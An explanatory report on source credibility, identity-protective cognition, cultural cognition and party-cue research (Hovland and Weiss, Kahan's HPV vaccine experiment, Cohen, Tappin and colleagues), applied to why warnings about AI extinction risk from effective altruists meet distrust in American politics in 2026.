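# Identity-protective cognition and distrusted messengers: AI risk warnings and effective altruism

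## Why people judge a warning by who gives it

When people cannot examine a danger for themselves, they judge a warning about it partly by who gives it. Psychologists have studied this since the mid-twentieth century as source credibility. More recent research examines identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or dismiss evidence, usually without noticing, to keep their standing in a group they belong to. Both are relevant to a dispute over warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and over effective altruism, a movement whose members have helped fund and spread those warnings. The dispute reached the highest levels of American politics in 2026.

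A legislator who hears such a warning can do little to test it. The machines it describes do not exist yet, so there is no record of accidents to check, and she would need years of study to tell a sound technical argument from a merely plausible one. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, describe how people without time or expertise usually cope with unfamiliar risks. They recall earlier misfortunes of the same kind, give special weight to people they regard as authorities, and respond to feelings such as dread or disgust. Nobody can recall an earlier catastrophe of this kind, which leaves people to rely more on authorities and feelings. Chaiken (1980) drew a more general distinction between working through a message in detail and relying on a simple rule about its source. Such rules usually serve people well, as when a patient takes a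 doctor's word about a scan.

### Competence and honesty

Modern research on messenger credibility largely begins with a classroom experiment at Yale. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or periodical, and the same text carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The submarine article was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Each article also came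 in two versions that drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, so that neither source always argued the same side.

Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings of an article. When the named author was trusted, the share of readings that moved a student's opinion towards the article's conclusion was 23.0 percentage points higher than the share that moved it away. When the author was distrusted, the difference was 6.6 points. The students also judged identical reasoning differently. Among those who already agreed with the article, 71.7% thought its conclusion was justified by the facts when the author was trusted, compared with 36.7% of those who did not already agree when the author was distrusted.

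Yet both groups had learned the same things. They scored 84.0% and 81.5% on a factual quiz right after reading, a difference well within chance. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". A distrusted messenger may therefore give a warning that people understand and still persuade few of them.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving them at about 12% and 14%. The delayed gain for distrusted sources is called the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss thought it arose because the students had stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing it. Hovland and Weiss did not expect the effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked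 that one brings the other to mind. This could well apply to a warning that its opponents regularly mention together with its messengers.

The experiment was limited because its subjects were all students in one course who had to read the articles they were given. It also had no group that read unsigned articles, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s hurt. The effect varied considerably by topic. The submarine article persuaded a net 36% of its readers under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s, while an article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under a Hollywood gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's. But the general finding has held up. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of studies, concluded that highly credible sources usually persuade more, though under certain conditions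 their credibility becomes a liability.

Hovland and his associates went on to divide credibility into judgements of a speaker's competence and honesty. Messenger credibility, in this sense, is how far a hearer thinks that a source both knows the truth and will tell it. The 1951 questionnaire measured only trustworthiness in general, so its results cannot show which of the two judgements mattered more. Readers presumably doubted *Pravda*'s honesty and the gossip columnist's competence, but with around thirty readers for each combination of article and source, the samples are too small to conclude that suspected dishonesty hurts a speaker more.

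People may trust a speaker's expertise but doubt their honesty, or the reverse. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, of whom 78% considered scientists qualified to do high-impact research but only 57% believed that most scientists are honest. Another 11% thought most scientists dishonest, and 31% chose the middle of the scale. So an audience can accept that a speaker knows the subject and still be undecided about their honesty. For example, a listener may grant that the head of an AI company understands the technology, but suspect that warnings about its power are a way of selling it. The same listener may think a philosopher who warns about AI is sincere but doesn't know how it works.

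A speaker can also report exactly what he believes but have come to believe it through a slanted view of the evidence. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argue that earlier researchers had conflated bias with untrustworthiness, and that listeners perceive the two separately, with separate effects on credibility. Much of the suspicion that falls on committed campaigners is suspicion of bias. Their critics think they are sincere but have talked one another into their beliefs.

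### Identity-protective cognition

People tend to see knowledge, honesty and impartiality in sources from their own group and to deny these qualities to out-group messengers, meaning sources they place in a rival political or cultural group. Kahan and colleagues treat this as well established. Group loyalty can therefore influence a hearer's judgement of a speaker even when it feels to the hearer like a plain assessment.

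Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, defines identity-protective cognition, the broader process, as a tendency to credit and dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that match the beliefs prevailing in one's group. The idea entered research on risk to explain why surveys in the United States had repeatedly found that white men worry less than women and minorities about dangers as different as pollution and handguns. Neither education nor access to information explained the difference. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, studied 1,800 people and traced it to white men with hierarchical and individualist values (later research places people on scales for both). These men were most sceptical when told that an activity tied to their own place in society was harmful. Race and sex had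 no influence independent of these values.

According to the same study, other groups react in the same way when they are threatened, so the theory does not apply only to sceptics. People have a social reason to find warnings of extinction by AI convincing when their friends and colleagues all take the possibility seriously, and silly when their friends laugh at it.

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that it can be "perfectly rational" for ordinary citizens to fit their view of the facts to their group's. Their opinions about climate change have no meaningful effect on the climate or on climate policy. But neighbours and workmates treat those opinions as a sign of which side they are on, and disagreeing with the group can end friendships. The argument applies better to voters than to legislators, whose beliefs do affect policy, although legislators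 also have supporters to keep. Kahan presents the theory as a very strong candidate for explaining why people divide over facts along political lines, not as proven.

Three other things resemble identity-protective cognition, and the closest is confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. A gardener convinced that eggshells keep off slugs remembers the lettuces that survived and blames the weather for the rest, even though no group he belongs to cares whether eggshells work. In Kahan's account of identity-protective cognition, attachment to a group produces both the existing belief and the response to new evidence, so the belief only appears to cause the response. Suppose a supporter of free markets rejects a report on global warming, then learns that accepting it would fit with his group's support for markets. Confirmation bias predicts that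 he will still reject the report, because his prior belief about the climate hasn't changed, while identity-protective cognition predicts that he will now give it more weight.

Identity-protective cognition differs from party loyalty, which can involve no weighing of evidence. A voter with no opinion about port fees backs her party's bill on them because she generally likes what the party does, and she would happily say so. Identity-protective cognition also differs from deliberate dishonesty. A lobbyist who testifies that a chemical is safe while privately accepting that it is dangerous has judged the evidence correctly and misreported it, whereas a person engaged in identity-protective cognition sincerely believes the conclusion. This is one reason why accusing such a person of bad faith tends to be mistaken.

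### AI risk warnings and effective altruism

In this report, an AI risk warning is a claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, not a warning about lost jobs, fraud or biased software. The usual argument starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building systems that equal or surpass people at every task. If they succeed, people will live alongside something more capable than themselves, and they may be unable to correct or stop it unless its makers have found a way to keep it acting on human values. *What is effective altruism?*, the movement's introduction to itself, compares this position to that of chimpanzees, whose future depends on what humans decide. The technical work of preventing such a loss of control is called AI alignment. Nobody can point to a case in which it has already happened, so both believers and sceptics have to reason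 from weaker systems and analogies.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its early reputation rested on causes such as insecticide-treated bed nets, which by the movement's figures save a child's life for about $5,500. Members look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which led many of them to AI when few other people were working on its dangers. Some also hold that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority, a view called longtermism, which makes extinction worse than any other disaster. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many followers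 now work at the top AI companies, often on safety. It cites a 2024 survey that found the movement was 70% left-leaning, mostly male and white, and 32 years old on average, so many conservatives would place its members in a rival group before hearing their views on AI. By then, the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading donor who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had already damaged the movement's reputation.

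### Three different reactions

People who react badly to a warning about AI risk from effective altruists may dislike or distrust the messenger, disbelieve the warning, or oppose the policy the messenger proposes, such as slower AI development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how members of the Trump administration reacted in all three ways within days in September 2026. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". President Trump said of the idea that AI might take over the world, "The whole thing is a hoax." The administration also argued that the approach to safety associated with the movement would let China get ahead. Each of these reactions can change without the others, though they are easy to mistake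 for a single attitude when they occur together.

People can dislike a messenger and still believe the warning. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) objects that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and calls on humanists to take the lead instead. Williams distrusts effective altruists but wants AI stopped, and faults them for opposing it too weakly. Someone else could admire the movement's work on malaria, donate through it every month, and still dismiss its warnings about AI as science fiction.

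People who agree about the risks of AI can also disagree about policy. An official may accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic and still oppose an American slowdown because they think a less careful country would get there first. Other people want rules without sharing the fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, while 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% supported the standards without expressing that concern. Worry also doesn't determine how strict a policy people favour. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it.

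Studies of distrusted messengers do not always separate belief in a claim, support for a policy, and opinion of the speaker. The four articles in the Yale study covered both questions of fact, such as whether a nuclear submarine was feasible, and questions of policy, such as whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription. The average opinion change, 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, combines the two. If an experiment finds only that people rate a speaker lower after learning the speaker's party, it does not show that they believe the speaker's warning less.

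## How shared values decide which expert is believed

In 2007 Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and four colleagues tested whether people's values affect which expert they believe about the risks of a new vaccine. They asked subjects about the risks rather than the experts, so nobody could mistake dislike of an expert for disbelief in what he said. The study tested cultural cognition, the thesis that people's values about how society should be organised shape what they believe about risks and whom they trust on them. The thesis grew out of an older theory about why communities fear some things and ignore others.

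### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that what people see as dangerous follows from what they see as blameworthy. Once a community agrees that an activity causes harm, its members have grounds to restrict it and condemn whoever does it. People therefore find it convenient to see danger in conduct they already disapprove of, and awkward to see it in conduct their own way of life depends on. Douglas had earlier written about the ancient Israelites, who believed that defying God's commandments would bring fever, blight and mildew. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan quotes Douglas and Wildavsky's view that modern disputes over risk are likewise part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

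Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how much sex, age, family or office decides what people may do and what they receive. "Group" is how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. Her main example with Wildavsky was pollution. People who prize competition tend to dismiss claims that industry is causing harm, because accepting them would lead to restrictions on commerce. People who prize rank also tend to dismiss them, because the claims imply that those in charge have done their job badly. But people who favour equality and solidarity find the claims easy to believe, because they already see industry as a source of unfairness and selfishness.

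The theory was hard to test. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, used surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland to build separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Later researchers often found that answers to the questions within a scale did not correlate, and that some people scored high on scales meant to be opposites. The theory makes no clear prediction about someone who counts as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

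Kahan's group instead used two scales, each running from one outlook to its opposite, so that nobody could score high on both outlooks. The researchers call a person's position on the two scales a worldview. The first scale runs from hierarchical to egalitarian. Agreeing that "The women's rights movement has gone too far" moves a person towards the hierarchical end, and agreeing that "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society" moves them towards the egalitarian end. The second scale runs from individualist to communitarian. Its statements include the individualist "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money" and the communitarian "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met".

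The vaccine study used 12 statements for the first scale and 18 for the second. Answers within each scale were consistent, with reliability scores of 0.80 and 0.82 out of 1. Together the scales give four broad types, and the group's experiments mostly compare two opposite ones, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Kahan pictures a hierarchical individualist as a cowboy who resents any interference with his ranch but expects everyone on it to keep to a fixed role.

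Kahan and his colleagues also changed Douglas and Wildavsky's explanation, which held that people adopt beliefs about risk because those beliefs help to sustain their way of life. Many social scientists distrust explanations of this kind because they seem to treat a community as something that can act on its own needs. Kahan's group looked for processes in individual minds that would produce the same pattern. Two of these were identity-protective cognition and biased assimilation, which means reading mixed evidence as support for what one already believes. They also proposed that hearers use shared values to decide which experts belong to their own group, and so which to trust. One of the colleagues, Paul Slovic, had pioneered the psychological study of how people perceive risk. Douglas had criticised his work for leaving out politics, but she wrote that an alliance between their approaches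 "would be like going to heaven".

### Values and the fears of white men

The group's 2007 study was an early test of the scales. It traced white men's lower concern about risk to hierarchical and individualist values. Kahan and colleagues note that women worry more than men even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. African American men are about as worried as women, which is evidence against the idea that women worry more because of their role as carers.

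Worldviews accounted for the difference between races in concern about the environment, but income, education and political ideology did not. Kahan attributes the difference between the sexes to how they gain standing. In hierarchical communities, men gain it through positions in industry and government and women gain it mainly in the home, so the claim that industry is dangerous threatens men more. The researchers found a similar pattern for guns, which these communities associate with the male roles of protector and provider.

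Kahan repeated the analysis with new survey data in *Key Insight*, a 2013 Cultural Cognition Project blog post. White men who were both hierarchical and individualist, less than a sixth of the population, again accounted for the whole difference, this time in worry about climate change. Kahan also reasoned that these men should worry more than others when the supposed danger comes from regulation that threatens their own roles, and he reports that the new data supported this. The result makes it less likely that they are just bolder than everyone else. Kahan was checking his own finding, though he adds that other researchers have supported it with different methods.

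Surveys like these show that values and fears are correlated, but they cannot show how one leads to the other or whether a speaker's identity plays a part.

### The HPV vaccine experiment

The vaccine in the 2007 experiment protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. American health officials had recommended it for girls of 11 or 12, and several states were considering requiring it for school, which divided people over sexual morality and government compulsion. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical people to see more risk in the vaccine because the programme seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms, and individualists to see more because of the compulsion.

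The researchers surveyed 1,538 American adults from a national online panel, whose worldviews they had measured beforehand. Each person answered seven questions, including whether the vaccine was safe for young girls, whether it would make them more sexually active, and how beneficial universal vaccination would be. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores for people who saw more risk and less benefit. Six of the questions concerned the vaccine's effects and one concerned the need for a policy against HPV, so the score mostly reflects what people believed rather than which law they wanted.

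What the subjects read beforehand depended on the condition:

- In the first condition, 254 people learned only that some public health experts favoured universal vaccination and others opposed it.
- In the second, 252 people also read two short arguments, side by side, from unnamed "opposing policy experts". One said that the vaccine would protect girls against the forms of HPV behind 70% of the cancers it causes, and that the government had certified it as safe. The other said that cervical cancer was rare, that the vaccine did nothing about the remaining 30%, and that vaccinated girls would feel safe enough to take more sexual risks.
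- In the third, 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each below a photograph of a man and a list of his books.

The photographs and book titles were source cues, information about who was speaking, not what he said. The researchers invented four experts, one for each of the four worldviews, and described all of them as professors at major universities. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. The egalitarian communitarian's books included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The hierarchical communitarian had written *The Limits of Individual Rights*, and the egalitarian individualist *A Free Market Defense of Workplace Equality*. None of the books was about vaccines or medicine. All four experts were white men, so that differences in race or sex would not affect the results.

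To check that readers would see the experts as intended, the researchers showed the photographs and book lists to other people and asked them to guess how each man would answer the worldview questions. They revised the profiles until the guesses reliably put each of the four experts in a different corner of the two worldview scales. They also used the guesses to give each expert a position on the same scales as the subjects.

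The researchers then matched experts to arguments at random. Any of the four could argue for or against the vaccine, opposite any of the other three, which made 12 combinations. One reader might see the expert who wrote *The War on American Manhood* warn against vaccinating girls, while another might see him recommend it in the same words an egalitarian expert used for other readers. Because the wording of each argument stayed the same, any difference in how these readers responded had to come from the experts' apparent values or from chance.

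### Measuring how close an expert seems

For each subject in the third condition, the researchers calculated a cultural affinity score:

affinity = distance to the pro-vaccine expert − distance to the anti-vaccine expert

Distance here is the length of the straight line between two people plotted by hierarchy on one axis and individualism on the other. A positive score means the subject's values are closer to the vaccine opponent's.

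For example, an invented subject scores 2.8 on hierarchy and 2.9 on individualism. The expert arguing for the vaccine is at 2.2 and 2.1. The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, so the distance between the subject and this expert is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. The expert arguing against the vaccine is at 2.8 and 3.1, only 0.2 from the subject. The subject's affinity score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each expert argued the other's side, the score would be −0.8.

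The researchers estimated how perceived risk varied with this score and with the subjects' own worldviews:

risk = 1.43 + (0.42 × hierarchy) + (0.14 × individualism) + (0.19 × affinity)

For the invented subject, this gives a risk score of 3.16 when the like-minded expert opposes the vaccine and 2.86 when he supports it. The subject's values and the two arguments are the same in both cases. The score of an egalitarian communitarian who saw the same two experts would change in the opposite direction, so the gap between such people depends on which expert makes which argument.

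The estimated scores for typical members of the two groups were as follows.

| What subjects read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Experts on the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Experts on swapped sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

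As an American newspaper reader would guess, the hierarchical individualist is expected to oppose the vaccine and the egalitarian communitarian to support it.

Even without named experts, the gap more than tripled when people read balanced arguments. Both groups became more worried, hierarchical individualists by 0.71 points and egalitarian communitarians by 0.30. The same researchers found a sharper division in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, which about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about. Kahan reports that among people who had read nothing about it, about six in ten of each type thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Among those who had read balanced information, an estimated 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so. People can evidently read the same evidence about a technology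 differently even when they have no existing opinion about it.

The size of the gap over the vaccine depended on which expert made which argument. The gap was largest, at 0.83, when each group heard the argument it was inclined to accept from the expert who shared its values. When the experts swapped arguments, it fell to 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero, and the two groups' positions reversed on whether the vaccine was safe for young girls.

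### How much weight the estimates can bear

All the scores in the table are estimates from statistical models, not averages of particular groups' answers. This matters most for the conditions with named experts. The 1,032 participants were spread over 12 combinations, so about 86 saw each one, and perhaps twenty of those were hierarchical individualists. That is too few to measure the gap directly, so Kahan and colleagues fitted one straight line to everybody and read off its two ends, where affinity is as high or as low as it can be. The gap of 0.50 for equally close experts lies in the middle, and the other two lie 0.33 or 0.34 on either side of it. The widening and the disappearance of the gap are therefore a single finding, which depends on the line staying straight at its ends, where there are few people to check it. The estimated fall from 0.83 to 0.16 is also imprecise. Its standard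 error is 0.24, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The influence on any one person was modest. Worldviews and affinity together explained only 7% of the variation in perceived risk. Switching from the least to the most favourable pair of experts moved a typical hierarchical individualist by about a third of a point, whereas simply reading the two arguments had raised the average score by half a point in the earlier conditions. A small effect can still matter politically when it moves large groups in opposite directions, but it would be wrong to conclude that people believe whatever their side's expert tells them.

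The researchers tested the first two conditions in April 2007 and the one with named experts in August, so news about the vaccine in between could have contributed to the rise from 0.57 to 0.83. The comparison between expected and swapped sides is more reliable because both estimates come from August.

Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how shared values made an expert more persuasive. They did not ask subjects whether they thought the experts knowledgeable, honest or likeable. The affinity score also does not separate attraction from repulsion. It records only which of the two experts was closer to the subject, so readers may have trusted the man who resembled them or recoiled from the other. The Yale experiment with Oppenheimer and *Pravda* had the same weakness. The difference matters for a warning with unpopular messengers. If repulsion explains the result, an unpopular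 messenger harms the warning even when nobody argues against it, but if attraction explains it, the harm may come mainly from a trusted opponent.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

In the vaccine experiment, readers saw an expert's values and then judged his claim. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested the reverse in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asking whether a scientist's claim affects who regards him as an expert. They had each participant imagine a friend who was trying to decide what to think about climate change, nuclear power or carrying concealed handguns. The friend was thinking of buying a book on the subject and wanted to know whether its author was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert".

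Subjects saw the author's photograph, his credentials and a passage from the book. The book on nuclear power was by Oliver Roberts, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley with a doctorate from Princeton and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Each subject read one of two versions of the passage, chosen at random. In one, Roberts wrote that engineers could safely bury radioactive waste deep in bedrock, and that natural formations in Africa had contained similar material for about two billion years. In the other, he warned that nobody could guarantee that the rock or the containers would hold.

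His photograph and credentials were identical in both, but subjects were, in Kahan's words, "overwhelmingly more likely" to accept him as an expert when his position suited their worldview. This held for all three topics. A single question covered both his knowledge and his trustworthiness, so the answers don't show whether sceptical readers thought Roberts was incompetent or dishonest. Their doubts may have been reasonable, since a claim that readers have good grounds to think false is some evidence against the person making it.

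If people discount experts in this way for years, they will end up disagreeing about what experts in general believe. The researchers surveyed a large representative sample of American adults and found this disagreement over climate change, nuclear waste and gun laws. They also compared the answers with the National Academy's reports. Whenever a report contradicted the position that suited a group's worldview, that group thought scientific opinion differed from the report. Egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists both made this mistake. Kahan infers that both sides respect scientists, but that people more readily notice and remember the ones who agree with them.

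People who reject a scientific consensus may therefore believe that they are following it. Adding distinguished signatories to a warning may do little to persuade them, because they can discount each one for having signed. In the vaccine experiment, an expert who shared people's values could make an unwelcome argument more acceptable to them. Here the scientist had excellent credentials but no stated values, and participants still judged him by his conclusion.

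### Disputes about the worldview scales

These findings depend on the two scales, and to the extent that the scales ask about politics, it is unsurprising that they predict political disagreements about risk. Someone who agrees that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money, for example, has already revealed a good deal about how they will see a compulsory vaccine. Kahan answers that worldviews predicted concern about the environment, guns and several other risks better than political ideology, education, income or personality did. The problem is less serious for the experiments than for the surveys. An overlap between the scales and the vaccine questions could make the two groups disagree, but it would not explain why their disagreement changed depending on which expert was randomly assigned to which argument.

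The scales are also very American, so the results are evidence only about Americans until someone writes versions for other countries. Douglas raised this objection, particularly about the hierarchy scale, whose statements refer to welfare cheats and to discrimination against whites and blacks. Critics had already shown that Dake's older questions worked badly in translation, and Kahan suspects that his own would too. He considers this a reason to write new questions for each country, since a Swede and an American may share an outlook but express it through different statements.

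Followers of Douglas object that Kahan has changed the theory as well as the questions. In many versions of the theory, people who live under strict ranks but have little solidarity with others become fatalists, who think it is pointless to try to reduce risks. Kahan instead classifies these people as hierarchical individualists, who worry little about pollution and may be alarmed by gun control. This group produced the most striking survey results, so the disagreement affects what those results show about the original theory. Kahan replies that he has never understood how fatalism could be a shared way of life, and that he would rather have scales that predict what people fear than scales that match the theory.

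The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised a deeper objection, suggesting that worldviews belong to institutions and not to people. In his account, someone thinks like an individualist on a trading floor and like an egalitarian at a community meeting, and a questionnaire measures only their outlook at the time. Kahan proposed testing this by moving people at random between such settings to see whether their fears changed. He doubted they would, because people's opinions on issues like climate change seem fairly stable, but he knew of nobody who had tried it. If Rayner were right, an official might judge the same expert's warning differently in a party meeting and in a laboratory.

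## What party labels do to a message, and how much

Hardly anyone knows where an expert stands on Kahan's two scales, but people often know, or think they know, which party a speaker supports. A party cue is information about the speaker's own party, or about whether a party's leaders support or oppose what the speaker recommends. Researchers have tested party cues on larger samples than the HPV experiment used, so their results give a better idea of how much a label changes what people believe.

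### Shortcut or lens

A party cue can replace reading the message. A voter who sees that her party opposes a bill may stop there, assuming that people with her values have already read it. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* calls this "limited information rationality" and describes educated people as the most efficient at it, because they recognise cues more easily. A cue can also change how people read the message. The voter may study the whole bill but notice its costs, when she would otherwise have noticed its benefits.

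If people use a party label as a shortcut, those who see it should read the message less closely, remember less of it and respond very little to its content. If the label works as a lens, they should read and remember as much as people who don't see it, but interpret the message or judge its arguments differently. They might also do neither, and treat the label as one more piece of evidence.

Suppose that Republicans' average support for waterboarding terrorist suspects is 4.0 on a seven-point scale, that hearing only that Donald Trump favours it raises support to 4.5, and that reading only an argument against it lowers support to 3.7. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each account predicts for people who receive both the cue and the argument.

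| What people do with the cue | Support after cue and argument |
|---|---|
| Weigh it separately from the argument | 4.2 |
| Read the argument less favourably because of it | Between 4.2 and 4.5 |
| Use it in place of the argument | 4.5 |
| React against the argument | Above 4.5 |

### Cohen's welfare experiments

The best-known evidence for strong party cues comes from students with firm political views. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave each student a made-up newspaper report about either a generous or a harsh state welfare plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps and a guaranteed job afterwards. The harsh plan paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and little else. Few if any real American programmes were as extreme as either. In the report,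 95% of House Democrats and only 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

The 72 students whose answers Cohen analysed rated their support from 1 to 7.

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

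Liberals preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans, while conservatives preferred the generous plan from Republicans to the harsh one from Democrats. Yet when Cohen asked what had contributed to their opinions, they rated the plan's details an average of 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of typical Democrats or Republicans only 3.25. Students in a later experiment readily saw party influence in other people's opinions, especially those of their opponents.

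The students could tell the plans apart without party labels. A new group of liberals who read the plans unlabeled preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31. With labels, liberals preferred the harsh Democratic plan to the generous Republican one, by 5.00 to 3.20. Those who said they knew a lot about welfare were no less susceptible to the labels.

Cohen then tested whether the labels had made students read less carefully. Conservatives who saw both plans side by side with party labels reported reading as closely as those who saw no labels, and they remembered about as many details (9.8 compared with 10.1). This is evidence against the shortcut explanation. But the thoughts they wrote down were no more favorable to their party's plan, so the experiment did not support the lens explanation either. Cohen suspected that three minutes had been too short for them to list their thoughts properly.

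The next group, 49 liberals, had four minutes to read about a job-training programme for poor people. Some were told that Democrats opposed it. Their support was 3.67, compared with 4.97 among those who saw no party label. Most of the students who saw no label wrote an editorial in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who thought Democrats opposed it wrote one against. Both groups again remembered equal amounts, but those told of the Democrats' opposition listed more objections and more often pictured the jobs as menial or badly paid. Cohen estimated that this slant in their thoughts explained almost half of the label's effect.

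These small experiments tested students on invented policies and mainly measured support for a policy. Most of the reports also quoted politicians from both parties, so the students may have been responding partly to what their side argued. When Cohen removed the quotations in a test on 29 liberals, Democratic opposition lowered support for the generous plan by 1.13 points, compared with 1.55 in the earlier experiment. People follow their parties on real policies too. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* that Finnish voters' views shifted when their preferred parties introduced welfare reforms.

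NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow party cues. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. People seem to rely on labels partly because they lack information, as the shortcut account predicts, but laziness does not seem to be the main reason.

### When a leader and an argument disagree

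Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 real policy issues and 48 messages to test whether arguments are useless once a party has taken a position, as Cohen's results could suggest. According to Halber's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, more than 5,000 Americans took part in September 2021, all Trump-voting Republicans or Biden-voting Democrats. On each issue they saw their party leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither.

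On waterboarding, one of the 24 issues, Republicans assigned to the argument read that, according to a 2014 Senate report, the CIA itself had concluded that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Knowing that Trump favoured waterboarding did not make them discount this. Across all the issues, arguments moved people about as far when they knew that their leader disagreed as when they did not know their leader's position, which corresponds to the 4.2 in the invented example. The leaders' positions also had a large influence, often larger than that of the arguments, but the two effects added together.

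The researchers had expected partisans to follow their party, so they were not looking for this result. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis and found that it held up under further checks, but they did not run the experiment on new people. *Updating amidst Disagreement*, another study of party cues, similarly found that partisans who knew their own party's view still took the other party's position into account.

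This is much better evidence than Cohen's about how people treat arguments on familiar issues. It is less informative about distrusted messengers, because the cue was a leader's opinion of the policy rather than the identity of the argument's author. Trump's support for waterboarding gives a Republican no reason to think that the Senate report is wrong, but learning that Democrats wrote it might. The participants also saw the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually provide.

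### When the label belongs to the messenger

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Biden before the 2020 presidential election. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) used this endorsement to test what happens when a respected source takes a side. In the summer of 2021, half the participants read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed answers from 3,885 Biden and Trump supporters.

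Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. On a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 standard deviations moves someone from the middle to below about four-fifths of people. Biden supporters' trust rose very little. Trump supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge fell more than their trust in its impartiality, which is surprising because an endorsement is more obviously a sign of bias than of ignorance. They had already doubted its impartiality more than its knowledge, so they may have had less of that trust to lose.

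The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, while the Delta variant was spreading in the United States. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower, a fall of 38%, among those who had. They could still choose the Mayo Clinic or news websites, so they did not necessarily go without information. But distrust can keep people from reading a messenger's argument at all, and experiments that require people to read it cannot measure that effect.

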